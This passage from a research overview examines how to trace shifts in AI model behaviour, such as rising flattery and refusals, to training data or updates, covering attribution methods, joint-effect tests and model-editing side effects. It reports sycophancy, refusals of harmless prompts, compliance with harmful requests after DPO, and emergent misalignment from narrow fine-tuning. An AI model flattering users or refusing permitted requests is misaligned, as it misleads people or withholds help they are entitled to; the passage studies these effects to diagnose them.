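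Suppose that 20% of users' questions are personal one month and 40% are the next. Between the two months, the company updates its assistant, which raises flattery in answers to personal questions from 50% to 60% and leaves it at 10% for all other questions. Overall flattery rises from 18% to 30%. It would have been 26% with the new mix of questions and the old assistant, and 20% with the old mix and the new assistant. Of the 12-point rise, the change in questions therefore gets 9 points and the change in the assistant gets 3.

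This calculation needs no retraining, because the company can reweight the answers it already has. But it depends on a correct causal graph, and any common cause missing from the graph can distort the shares. It also treats the assistant as one mechanism, so dividing the assistant's 3 points between the new data and the new reward model would still require the retrained versions.

### Evidence for both effects

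To show that a change moved both flattery and refusals, the developer has to rule out three possibilities: that it moved neither, that it moved only flattery, and that it moved only refusals. Statisticians call this combination a composite null hypothesis.

In genetics, strict pleiotropy means that a variant is associated with more than one trait. Biswas, Chatterjee and Wang (2026) point out in *Testing Procedures for Strict Pleiotropy in Genetic Association Studies* that many methods for analysing several traits test only whether a variant is associated with at least one of them, so a single strong effect is enough for a positive result.

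Their simplest test calculates a p-value for each trait and uses the larger one. If it is below 0.05, the developer can reject the composite null hypothesis at the 5% level. If the change has no effect on refusals, for example, the p-value for refusals will be below 0.05 in only 5% of experiments, so the two p-values can't both be below 0.05 more often than that.

This reasoning holds even if the errors in the two results are correlated, so the company can measure both behaviours in the same models, which was risky with colocalisation. But it must treat each trained model as one observation, because counting thousands of answers from a single model as independent would make both p-values far too small. Both p-values should also come from the same comparison, such as the full update with and without the new data.

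Biswas and colleagues applied several tests to two proteins that change in Alzheimer's disease, amyloid-beta and phosphorylated tau. One genetic variant had a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻²⁸ for tau but only 0.019 for amyloid. An existing test called PLACO Plus, which multiplies the two z-scores, gave it a combined p-value of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, well below the usual threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ for genome-wide studies. The combined p-value was so low only because of the tau result, since the amyloid p-value was far above that threshold.

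Using the larger p-value makes real effects on both behaviours harder to detect. If an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting each effect, and the errors are independent, it has only a 64% chance of detecting both. Biswas and colleagues also offer a more powerful method that estimates how common each combination of effects is across all variants. In their data, it identified one variant as affecting both proteins although its p-value for tau was 0.15. The method had estimated that variants affecting both were about 90 times as common as those affecting only amyloid, so most of the evidence that this variant affects tau came from other variants. A company with four candidate changes can't estimate these frequencies reliably and should use the larger p-value.

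The test also extends to the claim that a variant affects at least r of K traits. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and checks whether the one in position r is below 0.05 / (K − r + 1). For example, to claim that a change shifted at least three of five behaviours, a company would need the third-smallest p-value to be below 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017. If the company tests several candidate changes, it has to lower the threshold further.

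### How to trace a behaviour to training examples

Removing a dataset and retraining shows what the whole dataset does. Doing the same for each of its 100,000 examples would take 100,000 runs, so researchers estimate the result instead. One method, the influence function, comes from statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to modern machine learning in 2017. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, give a formula for the influence of training example i on behaviour B:

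influence = −g_Bᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

Training tries to minimise a number called the loss, which is high when the model predicts its training examples badly. The symbols have the following meanings:

- g_i is the gradient of the loss on example i. It describes how that loss would change if each parameter increased slightly.
- g_B is the gradient of the behaviour, which needs a smooth measure such as the probability of a flattering answer.
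- H is the Hessian, a table that describes how the gradient of the total loss changes as the parameters change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the example's pull into an actual movement of the parameters.

Suppose a model has one parameter, with g_i = 2, H = 4 and g_B = −3. Increasing the example's weight by a small amount ε moves the parameter by −ε × 2 / 4 = −0.5ε, which changes the behaviour score by −3 × −0.5ε = 1.5ε. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, removing this one means setting ε to −1/1,000, so the score would fall by about 0.0015.

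The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that removing the example makes only a small difference. A large language model's Hessian also has too many entries to compute, so researchers approximate it or do without it. TracIn, for example, multiplies the two gradients together at several checkpoints and adds up the results.

Datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, learn from actual retraining. As Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, describe it, the method trains thousands of models on different subsets of the data and fits a linear formula to the results:

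predicted score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the subset contains example i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the estimated effect of including it. A company could make this practical by dividing its new data into 20 batches and training 200 small models, each on ten randomly chosen batches. But a linear formula averages over interactions. If it were fitted to the four versions of the invented assistant, its weights for flattery would be 9.5 for the new data and 10.5 for the reward model, the same as their Shapley shares.

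### Do two behaviours come from the same examples?

The company could fit one datamodel for flattery and another for refusals, then check whether the batches that raise flattery also lower refusals. As with colocalisation, it should fit each datamodel on a different set of trained models, so that the two don't share noise from the same random seeds.

A developer could use influence functions to rank training examples by their estimated effect on each behaviour, then compare the rankings. If the dataset has 100,000 examples, the top 1,000 for each of two behaviours would share about ten by chance. An overlap of 300 would be strong evidence for a shared cause only if the rankings track the behaviours, and both might reflect something else.

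Using reinforcement learning, Nautiyal trained a Qwen model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another one, "QZXBT", by giving some answers a bonus reward if they contained it. In an earlier, very similar set-up, retraining without the answers that received the bonus lowered the rate of this behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points with three seeds. Leaving out the same number of other answers made no difference, so the bonus answers were a cause of the behaviour.

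He then tested whether attribution methods could find these answers. Random guessing would be right about 9% of the time. Comparing the direction of each gradient with that of the behaviour was right 40%, 38% and 42% of the time with the three seeds. Ranking by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the behaviour, did about as well, at 42%, 40% and 39%.

The training algorithm compares several answers to the same prompt and produces no gradient if they all receive the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward, which produced gradients. Ranking training steps by gradient size would therefore find those with many such differences. The list would be the same for flattery and refusals, whether or not they shared a cause.

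Nautiyal next compared answers to the same prompt. The probability the model assigned to an answer predicted whether it contained "QZXBT" at least as well as any of the gradient methods did. After he adjusted for that probability, the direction method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 with the three seeds, where 0.5 is chance. When he generated new answers from the second model, the method's score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which was no longer clearly above chance. He found a more consistent signal in the gradients of the trigger word itself, but that may not help with behaviours like flattery that are spread over a whole answer.

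A better test of a shared cause is to remove the examples at the top of the flattery list, retrain, and measure both behaviours, then repeat this with the refusal list and with random examples. If removing the top examples from either list repairs both behaviours, and random removal doesn't, the behaviours probably depend on the same examples. If each removal repairs only one behaviour, the dataset is still a shared cause, but different examples within it are responsible, and the company may be able to keep some of them. A small overlap between the lists doesn't prove that different examples are responsible, because many examples may be interchangeable.

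### When removing a few examples works

Xiao and Aranguri used retraining to check their attribution method on OLMo 2. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter version sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. The checkpoint before DPO almost never did.

Their method compares patterns of internal values. For each prompt, the researchers run the new model's answer and the old model's answer through the old model, average the internal values in one layer over each answer, and subtract one average from the other to get a behaviour change vector. They then average these vectors over 150 prompts that showed the problem. For every training pair, they make a similar vector by subtracting the rejected answer's values from the chosen answer's. The pairs that rank highest are those whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the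 average behaviour change vector, as measured by cosine similarity.

The training set had 378,341 pairs. Xiao and Aranguri either removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs or swapped their chosen and rejected answers, then repeated the DPO stage. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to 120 test prompts, with 100 answers per prompt.

| How the pairs were ranked | Pairs removed | Answers swapped |
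|---|---|---|
| No change to the data | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Randomly | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Gradients | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Toxicity, according to an AI judge | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Behaviour change vector | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Removing the pairs that the vector identified worked much better than removing random ones, which is good evidence that they contributed to the behaviour. Swapping them lowered the rate by 78%, but swapping random pairs produced nearly half of that reduction, so the vector's choice of pairs accounts for only part of it. When only 3,000 pairs were removed, the vector did worse than gradients or the AI judge. The rate was 5.1% with the vector, 3.8% with gradients and 3.5% with the AI judge.

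The random removals also suggest how much results vary between retraining runs. Removing 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 random pairs gave rates of 6.8%, 8.2% and 6.7%. The reported error margins, about half a percentage point, cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

Xiao and Aranguri also looked for several behaviours at once. They calculated the similarity between many test prompts and many training pairs, then grouped prompts that matched similar pairs. The groups included bold headings, longer replies to greetings, and compliance with harmful requests. These behaviours all came from the same DPO stage, but they seemed to match different pairs within it. If so, the dataset was a shared cause, but different pairs in it caused different behaviours. Because retraining was so expensive, they did it only for harmful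 compliance, and the other matches remain untested.

### When the cause is spread through the data

Blank and colleagues tried the same approach on sycophancy in OLMo 3, but removing up to 60,000 pairs had little effect. They conclude that the signal is spread thinly through the dataset.

This result alone is not decisive, because they ran the new model's answers through the new model, a variant of the original formula that Xiao and Aranguri had found to be worse. But their other evidence also suggests a diffuse cause. A text search found only 11 conversations in which a user corrected a fact, and none of them showed the sycophantic behaviour. An AI judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones, so the data didn't generally reward agreement.

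Blank and colleagues also trained models on random samples of the data written by the two Qwen models. The models needed at least 75,000 pairs to reach the original level of sycophancy, so a developer could discard over 70% of the whole DPO dataset and still have the problem. Training on the 25,000 pairs that a second selection method ranked as most sycophantic gave a rate less than 3 points higher than training on 25,000 random pairs.

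This resembles Thomson's many small causes. The responsible change is the choice of which models wrote the answers, which a developer can reverse, rather than any short list of examples. Tracing behaviour to individual examples can therefore fail even when retraining with a candidate change reversed gives a clear answer.

### One training example, several effects

A training example can also have effects its author didn't intend. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) studied how single training examples change what triggers refusals in a small Llama model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal values into features, to select 75 features that differed between harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a linear formula that uses these features to predict how likely the model is to begin its answer with "I can't".

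Next, they took one small training step on each of 200 examples and recalculated the formula. An example can change the formula's weights by altering how strongly the features respond to a prompt or how likely the model is to refuse. One example taught the model to refuse to write a story about murdering a warthog. As expected, it strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, but it also strengthened the link for requests about religious or ethnic groups and weakened the one for copyright requests.

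These are changes to a simplified description of the model. The formula classified 64% to 70% of test prompts correctly, and on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts it was only 1.6 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common answer.

The retraining results are more useful because they involve two actual behaviours. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 74 of 100 harmful prompts and, judging by the published precision, about 4 of 100 harmless ones. Fine-tuning on all 200 examples raised these figures to 97 and about 38. Human reviewers then used the attributions to pick out misdirected examples, and retraining without them gave 96 and about 28. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts therefore seem partly separable, even though one dataset raised both.

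Habibi and colleagues caution that they used a single seed and didn't compare removing their selected data with removing the same amount at random. A smaller training set might have reduced the unnecessary refusals by itself.

### Plausible examples and influential ones

People often judge an attribution by whether the examples it finds look relevant. Bouadi and colleagues tested whether relevant examples are also the influential ones. They trained a small model to predict values in tables, using 5,000 artificial tasks, and recorded how a generator had made each one. They evaluated the model on 22 real datasets by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

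Removing the 5% of tasks with the highest influence scores and retraining lowered the AUC by 0.013. Removing random tasks lowered it by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four runs. The difference is small but probably real. Removing the top 10% lowered the AUC by 0.012, no more than removing 5% did, while removing a random 10% lowered it by 0.004. In the 10% test, TracIn and another established method, TRAK, barely beat random removal, and a method based on similar internal values did worse than random removal.

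The researchers also studied tasks containing "shortcuts", misleading patterns that a model can learn instead of the real relationship. When they ranked tasks by how much each made the model vulnerable to shortcuts, the share of shortcut tasks in TracIn's top 5% was 1.81 times the share in the whole collection, against 1.60 times for influence functions. But influence functions were better at finding the most important shortcut tasks. Removing the ones they ranked highest, rather than random ones, made a difference of 0.030, against 0.023 for TracIn.

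Other pairings of behaviours and task types gave weak or inconclusive results, and across the full ranking the scores identified relevant tasks only modestly better than chance. Bouadi and colleagues therefore treat relevance as supporting evidence and retraining as the test of influence. A developer who gets a list full of flattering answers can't assume that those examples made the model flatter.

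*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model broadly harmful. The researchers identified internal features that could make models give harmful answers, then searched a million web pages for text that activated them. The top results included stories about villains and domination, which looked like a plausible source.

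When the team fine-tuned models on 1,000 of these documents, lightly cleaned and presented as answers to prompts, at most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and in that case 32% were incoherent. The team then had GPT-4o-mini write new prompts and answers inspired by the same documents. Fine-tuning one model, Gemma 3, on these pairs made up to 10.4% of its answers misaligned, with fewer than 10% incoherent. Pairs inspired by random web pages made 4.0% of answers misaligned under the same settings. Both the subject matter and the form of the text therefore contributed.

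Even the successful fine-tuning doesn't show where the models originally acquired these features. Vetter and colleagues used a public collection of data because they didn't have the models' real pretraining data. They describe the attribution as correlational and say that a direct test would add or remove such documents during pretraining, which they didn't have the resources to do.

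## What do model editing studies show about one change with many effects?

In model editing, a researcher directly alters some of a model's parameters to change one fact or behaviour. Nothing else differs between the two versions, so the edit must have caused every difference in behaviour that exceeds measurement noise. Researchers can count how many other behaviours one known change affects. These counts could inform the prior probability, used in colocalisation, that one change moves two behaviours. Editing studies also show that a change can reverse a shift without being related to the shift's cause.

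### How ROME edits a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that changes a single fact in a model. For example, it can make the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle.

A language model passes each word, or piece of a word, through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. To find out where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, Meng and colleagues gave it 1,000 factual prompts and added random noise to the subject's name, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored some of the original internal values, a method called causal tracing. Restoring the feed-forward outputs of ten neighbouring middle layers at the end of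 the subject's name raised the average probability by as much as 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers store facts about the subject. They treat one matrix there, W, as a memory. It receives a vector k, the key, which identifies the subject, and produces a vector Wk, the value, which carries properties of that subject. If the columns of K are all the existing keys and the columns of V are their values, W should make WK as close to V as possible. The matrix with the smallest squared error satisfies

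WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The edited matrix, Ŵ, has to return a new value v∗ for one key k∗, so that Ŵk∗ = v∗, while disturbing the existing pairs as little as possible. Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for minimising an error under a constraint, give

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Lk∗ᵀ

where L is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Lk∗ᵀ. Multiplying by the inverse of C gives the edit:

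Ŵ = W + L(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, with L = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

The value of L follows from the requirement that Ŵk∗ equals v∗. The symbols have the following meanings:

- k∗ is the key for the subject. Meng and colleagues average it over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name.
- v∗ is the new value. An optimiser searches for a vector that makes the model predict the new answer but barely changes how it completes "[subject] is a".
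- C describes which directions keys commonly use. Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia text.
- L is the direction in which the edit shifts the matrix's output. It points from the old value to the new one.

The edit is "rank-one" because every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same row, (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ.

### Why one edit affects other inputs

The formula also shows what happens to every other input. For a different key k, the edited matrix produces

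Ŵk = Wk + L × (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk

The last part, (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk, is a single number, so the edit shifts all outputs along the same vector L. Only the size and sign of the shift differ between inputs.

Suppose keys have two components, C is the identity matrix, and k∗ = (1, 0). If W is also the identity and the new value is v∗ = (1, 2), then L = (0, 2). Now take a second input that is unrelated to the edited fact and has the key k = (0.3, 0.95). Because (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk is 0.3, the edit moves this input's output by 0.3 × (0, 2) = (0, 0.6), which is 30% of the change at k∗.

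C shifts these side effects from common inputs towards rare ones, which a test set is less likely to include. Suppose instead that k∗ = (1, 1), and that existing keys use the first component heavily, so that C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An input with the key (1, 0) then receives 10% of the edit, and one with the key (0, 1) receives 90%. If C were the identity matrix, each would receive 50%.

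A rank-one edit shifts a layer's output in only one direction, but later layers can turn that shift into varied behaviour because they combine it with information from the rest of the prompt and don't respond in proportion. Suppose a later part of the model becomes active only when its input exceeds 1, and the edit adds 0.6 to that input. A prompt that already supplied 0.5 now activates it, but one that supplied 0.2 doesn't. Another part might respond to the same shift in the opposite way. The edit could therefore lower refusals on some prompts, raise flattery on others and leave the rest unchanged.

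MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) explains that, for a single fact, MEMIT differs from ROME only in spreading the edit over several layers. Each of those layers then adds its own shift.

### Counting the side effects

Meng and colleagues built a dataset of false facts called CounterFact and inserted 7,500 of them into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. They also asked the model about similar subjects for which the original answer was still correct. For example, after an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model should still say that Robert Millikan's field was physics.

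| Method | New fact accepted | New fact accepted when reworded | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The first two columns give the share of cases in which the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. The last column gives the share in which it still assigned a higher probability to the true answer. MEND uses a separately trained network to turn an ordinary training step into a local edit. Fine-tuning on a single fact and MEND both changed the answers for many similar subjects, while ROME changed few.

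Those side effects barely showed up on another benchmark, which tests an unrelated fact after each edit. Accuracy was 24.2% without an edit, 24.2% after ROME and 23.2% after fine-tuning. Meng and colleagues consider this test insensitive because its questions come from a huge range of facts, while the damage is most likely among similar subjects. A developer who checks a random selection of behaviours after an update could miss a large effect in the same way.

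ROME looks much less precise when tested on other facts about the same subject. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark from 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects, averaging about 19 to 27 test questions per edit. An edit should change some of the answers, which they call a ripple effect, and leave others the same. They kept only successful edits and questions whose underlying facts the model knew beforehand. The table gives GPT-2 XL's accuracy after edits such as giving the musician Prince a new sibling.

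| What the question tests | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that should stay the same, such as Prince's mother | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |
| A logical consequence, such as the new sibling having Prince as a sibling | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| A fact reached through the new answer, such as the new sibling's profession | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| A fact reached through the subject, such as the siblings of the founder of Prince's record label | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |

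The edits changed some answers that should have stayed the same and failed to update others correctly. They did carry over to other names for the subject, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting. Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 wrong answers from each of several models. After ROME edits, between 20.5% and 27% of these were the old answer. The rest were different wrong answers, unrelated text or responses such as "unknown".

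How closely two behaviours are logically related is a poor guide to whether shifts in them share a cause. A single change could alter one behaviour, leave a closely related one alone, and also alter one that seems unrelated.

How a developer makes a change also affects how far it spreads. Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt, beginning with "Imagine that", without changing the model's parameters. Average accuracy was higher than with ROME, by more than 10 points for GPT-NeoX and by 29 points for LLaMA. An instruction in a system prompt may likewise have different side effects from training aimed at the same result.

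Changing one fact can also damage a model's writing in general. Fine-tuning GPT-J on one fact cut Meng and colleagues' measure of varied wording from 621.8 to 387.8, meaning the text became very repetitive. Editing with ROME barely changed this score, but 15 volunteers found the edited model's text somewhat less fluent than text from a model edited with a more restrained form of fine-tuning.

These studies date from 2022 and 2023 and used models that are now old. Recent work has paid more attention to how researchers measure side effects. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) checks for them at three levels: other prompts that need the same words as the edited ones, the full range of next-word probabilities on random text, and general benchmarks. It also applies 100 edits to OLMo-7B in succession, in three orders, to see whether the side effects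 build up. A developer could use this design to study small updates that accumulate over many releases.

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) compares the k most probable next words before and after an edit and calculates the share that stays the same. If four of the top five remain, the overlap is 0.8. This measure can reveal a change even when the most probable word stays the same. But it ignores order, so if the top two words swap places, the model's answer changes and the overlap is still 1.

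This makes editing results hard to turn into a prior. ROME edits to GPT-2 XL had a net effect of under 3 percentage points on similar subjects, while the model lost about 62% of its previously correct answers about the edited subject. The two tests score answers differently, but most of the gap probably comes from the choice of questions. The edits also change facts, which are unlike refusals or flattery, so a company would do better to base its prior on records of its own past adjustments.

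### Predicting and limiting the spread

In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to use the unedited model to predict which other facts an edit would affect. For each of two facts, they calculated the gradient of the right answer's probability with respect to the model's parameters. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine similarity between the two gradients. It is 1 if the same small change to the parameters raises both probabilities fastest, and 0 if the gradients are perpendicular.

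The link with ROME is easiest to see in a single matrix. If the matrix's input is the key k, the gradient is gkᵀ, where g describes how the answer's probability depends on the matrix's output. The similarity of two such gradients is the similarity of their g vectors times the similarity of their keys. In the earlier example, the keys (1, 0) and (0.3, 0.95) have a similarity of about 0.3. If the g vectors have a similarity of 0.5, GradSim is 0.15. The edit still shifts the matrix's output for the second input by 30% as much as for the first, but that may have little effect on the second input's answer.

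Qin and colleagues tested ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 with the benchmark from Cohen and colleagues. GradSim's correlation with how well an edit spread was as high as 0.85 for facts that should change, but they found no significant correlation for facts that should stay the same. This seriously limits its use for studying spillover, because developers most need to predict unintended changes.

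Two failures in edited models suggest why a model's links between facts can differ from logical ones. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients of the original and negated statements were very similar, so an edit that raised the probability of one also raised the probability of the other. The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked which language he speaks, and the gradients for that wrong answer were closer to those for the edited fact than the gradients for "Arabic" were.

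A successor, *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026), uses the model's internal values instead of gradients. On average, its scores' rank correlation with the observed ripple effects was 62.2% higher than that of gradient-based methods, and the scores took less than half the time to compute. The 62.2% is a relative improvement, so it doesn't show that the predictions are accurate. The paper describes its evidence as correlational, as Qin and colleagues do theirs. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) had already argued that correlations between internal representations, more than logical relationships, are the main source of ripple effects.

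Researchers can use such scores to choose which facts to protect. One method, AlphaEdit, which *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites, protects them with a null-space constraint. The constraint removes every direction that the protected keys use from the edit, so the edit doesn't change the output for those keys.

Protecting one input can make the edit affect others more. In the two-component example, protecting the input (0.3, 0.95) means replacing the row (1, 0) in the edit with (0.91, −0.29), which gives zero when multiplied by that input. But L has to grow by about 10% to compensate, and the new row points closer to some other inputs. An input with the key (0.6, −0.8) would have received 60% of the original edit and now receives 85%. Real keys have thousands of components, which leaves far more room to avoid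 such conflicts, but the edit can still change facts that nobody chose to protect.

### When fine-tuning has to spill over

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that, under certain conditions, fine-tuning a model by gradient descent on a few examples must also change its behaviour on others. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The result holds even though fine-tuning can change every parameter, whereas ROME changes only one matrix.

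Each fine-tuning example has gradients, and together these span a set of directions called the fine-tuning tangent space. When training moves the parameters only slightly, nearly all of the movement stays within this space. The overlap condition asks what that movement does to other inputs. For every direction in the space, take a step of length one and calculate the average squared change in the model's outputs on those inputs. The smallest result over all directions has to be at least γ², where γ is greater than zero. The theorem then says that

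average squared change on other inputs ≥ c × (γ‖r₀‖ / (ασ))²

The remaining symbols have the following meanings:

- ‖r₀‖ is the size of the initial gap between the model's outputs on the fine-tuning examples and their targets.
- σ is the largest change in those outputs that a parameter step of length one can produce.
- α is a scaling factor for the outputs, which can be set to 1.
- c is a positive constant.

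A model with two parameters illustrates the reasoning. Its output is the sum of each parameter multiplied by the matching component of the input. A developer wants to raise the output for the input (1, 0) by 4. Gradient descent moves the parameters by (4, 0), the smallest movement that achieves this. The output for the input (0.3, 0.95) then rises by 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, which is 30% of the intended change, the same share as with ROME. γ² is 0.3² = 0.09, and multiplying it by the square of the intended change, 16, gives the squared change for the second input, 1.44.

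Penalising large movements of the parameters doesn't solve the problem, because the direction of the movement matters as well as its length. A penalty that cut the movement from (4, 0) to (2, 0) would halve both the intended and the unwanted change, so the ratio of unwanted to intended change would still be 30%. A movement of (4, −1.26) is slightly longer than (4, 0), but it would raise the output for the first input by 4 and leave the output for the second almost unchanged. Ordinary gradient descent never finds this solution, because the output for the fine-tuning example doesn't depend on the second parameter.

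Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on a linear model, a two-layer network, and a small network with one attention layer. They trained each on two artificial groups of inputs, then fine-tuned it on a few examples from the first group with changed targets and measured the effect on the second group. Each group lay close to its own set of six directions, and the researchers varied how many of the six the groups shared. With 32 fine-tuning examples and 40 trials per setting, the average squared change on the second group rose from 0.0026 with no shared directions to 0.1555 with all six shared in the linear model, and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention network. Penalizing parameter movement substantially reduced that movement in the attention network, but the change on the second group was still large when the groups shared many directions.

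In another experiment, spillover grew as the second group's inputs moved further from the first group's. Awasthi and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that fine-tuning mainly affects similar inputs. However, they increased the distance by making the second group's inputs larger, which in a linear model also makes every change in the output larger, so part of the growth is due to scale alone. The experiment with shared directions is better evidence for their explanation.

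The team didn't test any language models. The theorem assumes a squared-error loss and a small movement of the parameters. Its guarantee also weakens as the number of fine-tuning examples grows, because it depends on the direction that affects other inputs least. An update with thousands of preference pairs may fall well outside these conditions. Still, the theorem makes it less surprising that one small dataset could shift both refusals and flattery. If the dataset's tangent space overlaps with the directions that affect each kind of prompt, the model's outputs will change on both, though the theorem doesn't show whether the model will refuse more or less.

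### Does a successful edit show where a fact is stored?

ROME edits middle layers because causal tracing suggested that the model stores facts there. Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best, on average, at around the same layers, and took this as support for their account. Hase and colleagues checked whether tracing results also match the best layers to edit for individual facts.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* used causal tracing to estimate where GPT-J stored each of 652 facts, then edited each fact at several layers. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, but edits at the usual layers still worked. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding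 the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues found much the same with editing methods other than ROME, with another model and dataset, and when they measured how well edits carried over to rewordings or left similar subjects unaffected. These tests matter because ROME achieved an average of over 96% of the maximum possible improvement at every tested layer except the last. That left little variation between facts, which could have made ROME's success hard to predict from anything else.

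They also tried tasks that more closely resemble causal tracing, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or making the model recall it when noise obscures the subject's name. Across the tasks and editing methods, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. The link was strongest for recall under noise, the task most like tracing, but choosing a fixed early or middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose one.

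Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing can still show where a model carries a piece of information, even though it doesn't show where a change can override it. Information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer may override what others contribute. They tested short English statements of fact on models with up to 6 billion parameters, and other kinds of behaviour might give different results.

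Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that changing part of a model's internal values can activate a dormant pathway, one that doesn't normally affect the output. The model then behaves as if the researcher had altered the mechanism it normally uses. They link this effect to rank-one editing and suggest that it explains why edits can work in places where the model doesn't seem to store the fact. They also say that interventions on internal values can still be informative when additional evidence supports them.

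*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) extended the question from single facts to truthfulness. In a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads (separate units within the attention parts), earlier researchers had identified the 16 heads whose values best distinguished true answers from false ones. Shifting those values made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated the procedure with 16 random sets of 16 heads and found it much less effective, which seemed to confirm that the chosen heads were special.

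They then used training, instead of a simple formula, to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these better edits, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as training that could alter the heads in every layer. The earlier difference between chosen and random heads had come largely from the weakness of the original edits.

Even a single head could be enough. Wang and Veitch tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were as effective. If that proportion held across the whole model, roughly 200 heads would work, so it would make little sense to call any one of them the place where the model stores truthfulness.

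### From a working edit to the original cause

A developer investigating the invented update might find an edit to one layer that returns refusals to 92% and flattery to 15%. This would not show that the edit had reversed a shared cause, because a sufficiently flexible edit could override both shifts even if the reward model had lowered refusals and the system prompt had raised flattery. If such an edit is about equally likely to succeed whether the causes are shared or distinct, its success has a Bayes factor close to 1 and should hardly change the developer's opinion.

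If a single edit to the old version of the model lowers refusals and raises flattery, then one change can produce both shifts, but the company may still have made two.

If the developer trained the edit to repair both behaviours, its success with both is little evidence that they are linked. If the developer trained it only to restore refusals, and flattery fell too, the behaviours are probably linked in the current model. The developer should compare equally effective edits elsewhere in the model, since Wang and Veitch's results suggest that there may be many. If flattery falls with nearly all of them, the link is unlikely to be specific to one location. The link may still have existed before the update, in which case it doesn't show what the update did.

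A developer can also compare the effects of the edit and the update on behaviours that weren't used to choose the edit. Suppose the update made answers 20% longer and less accurate in French, and the edit to the old version does neither. Then the edit can't be equivalent to the whole update, although it might match one component. A close match on many such behaviours would be better evidence that the two are equivalent, but different changes can have similar effects.

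A model's parameters occasionally contain direct evidence of how it was changed. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one form of a ROME edit may help to identify the edited layer, and how the edited matrix may help to identify the type of fact. A developer with the old and new checkpoints could subtract one from the other and look for a matrix whose difference is rank-one. Finding one wouldn't prove that someone had used ROME, because some kinds of fine-tuning, including the one Wang and Veitch used, also make rank-one changes. Ordinary training on new preference data alters many matrices in more complicated ways, so the developer would need the training records to know which changes the company made, and would have to retrain the model to learn what each one did.

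## Is there one internal cause behind the broad effects of narrow fine-tuning?

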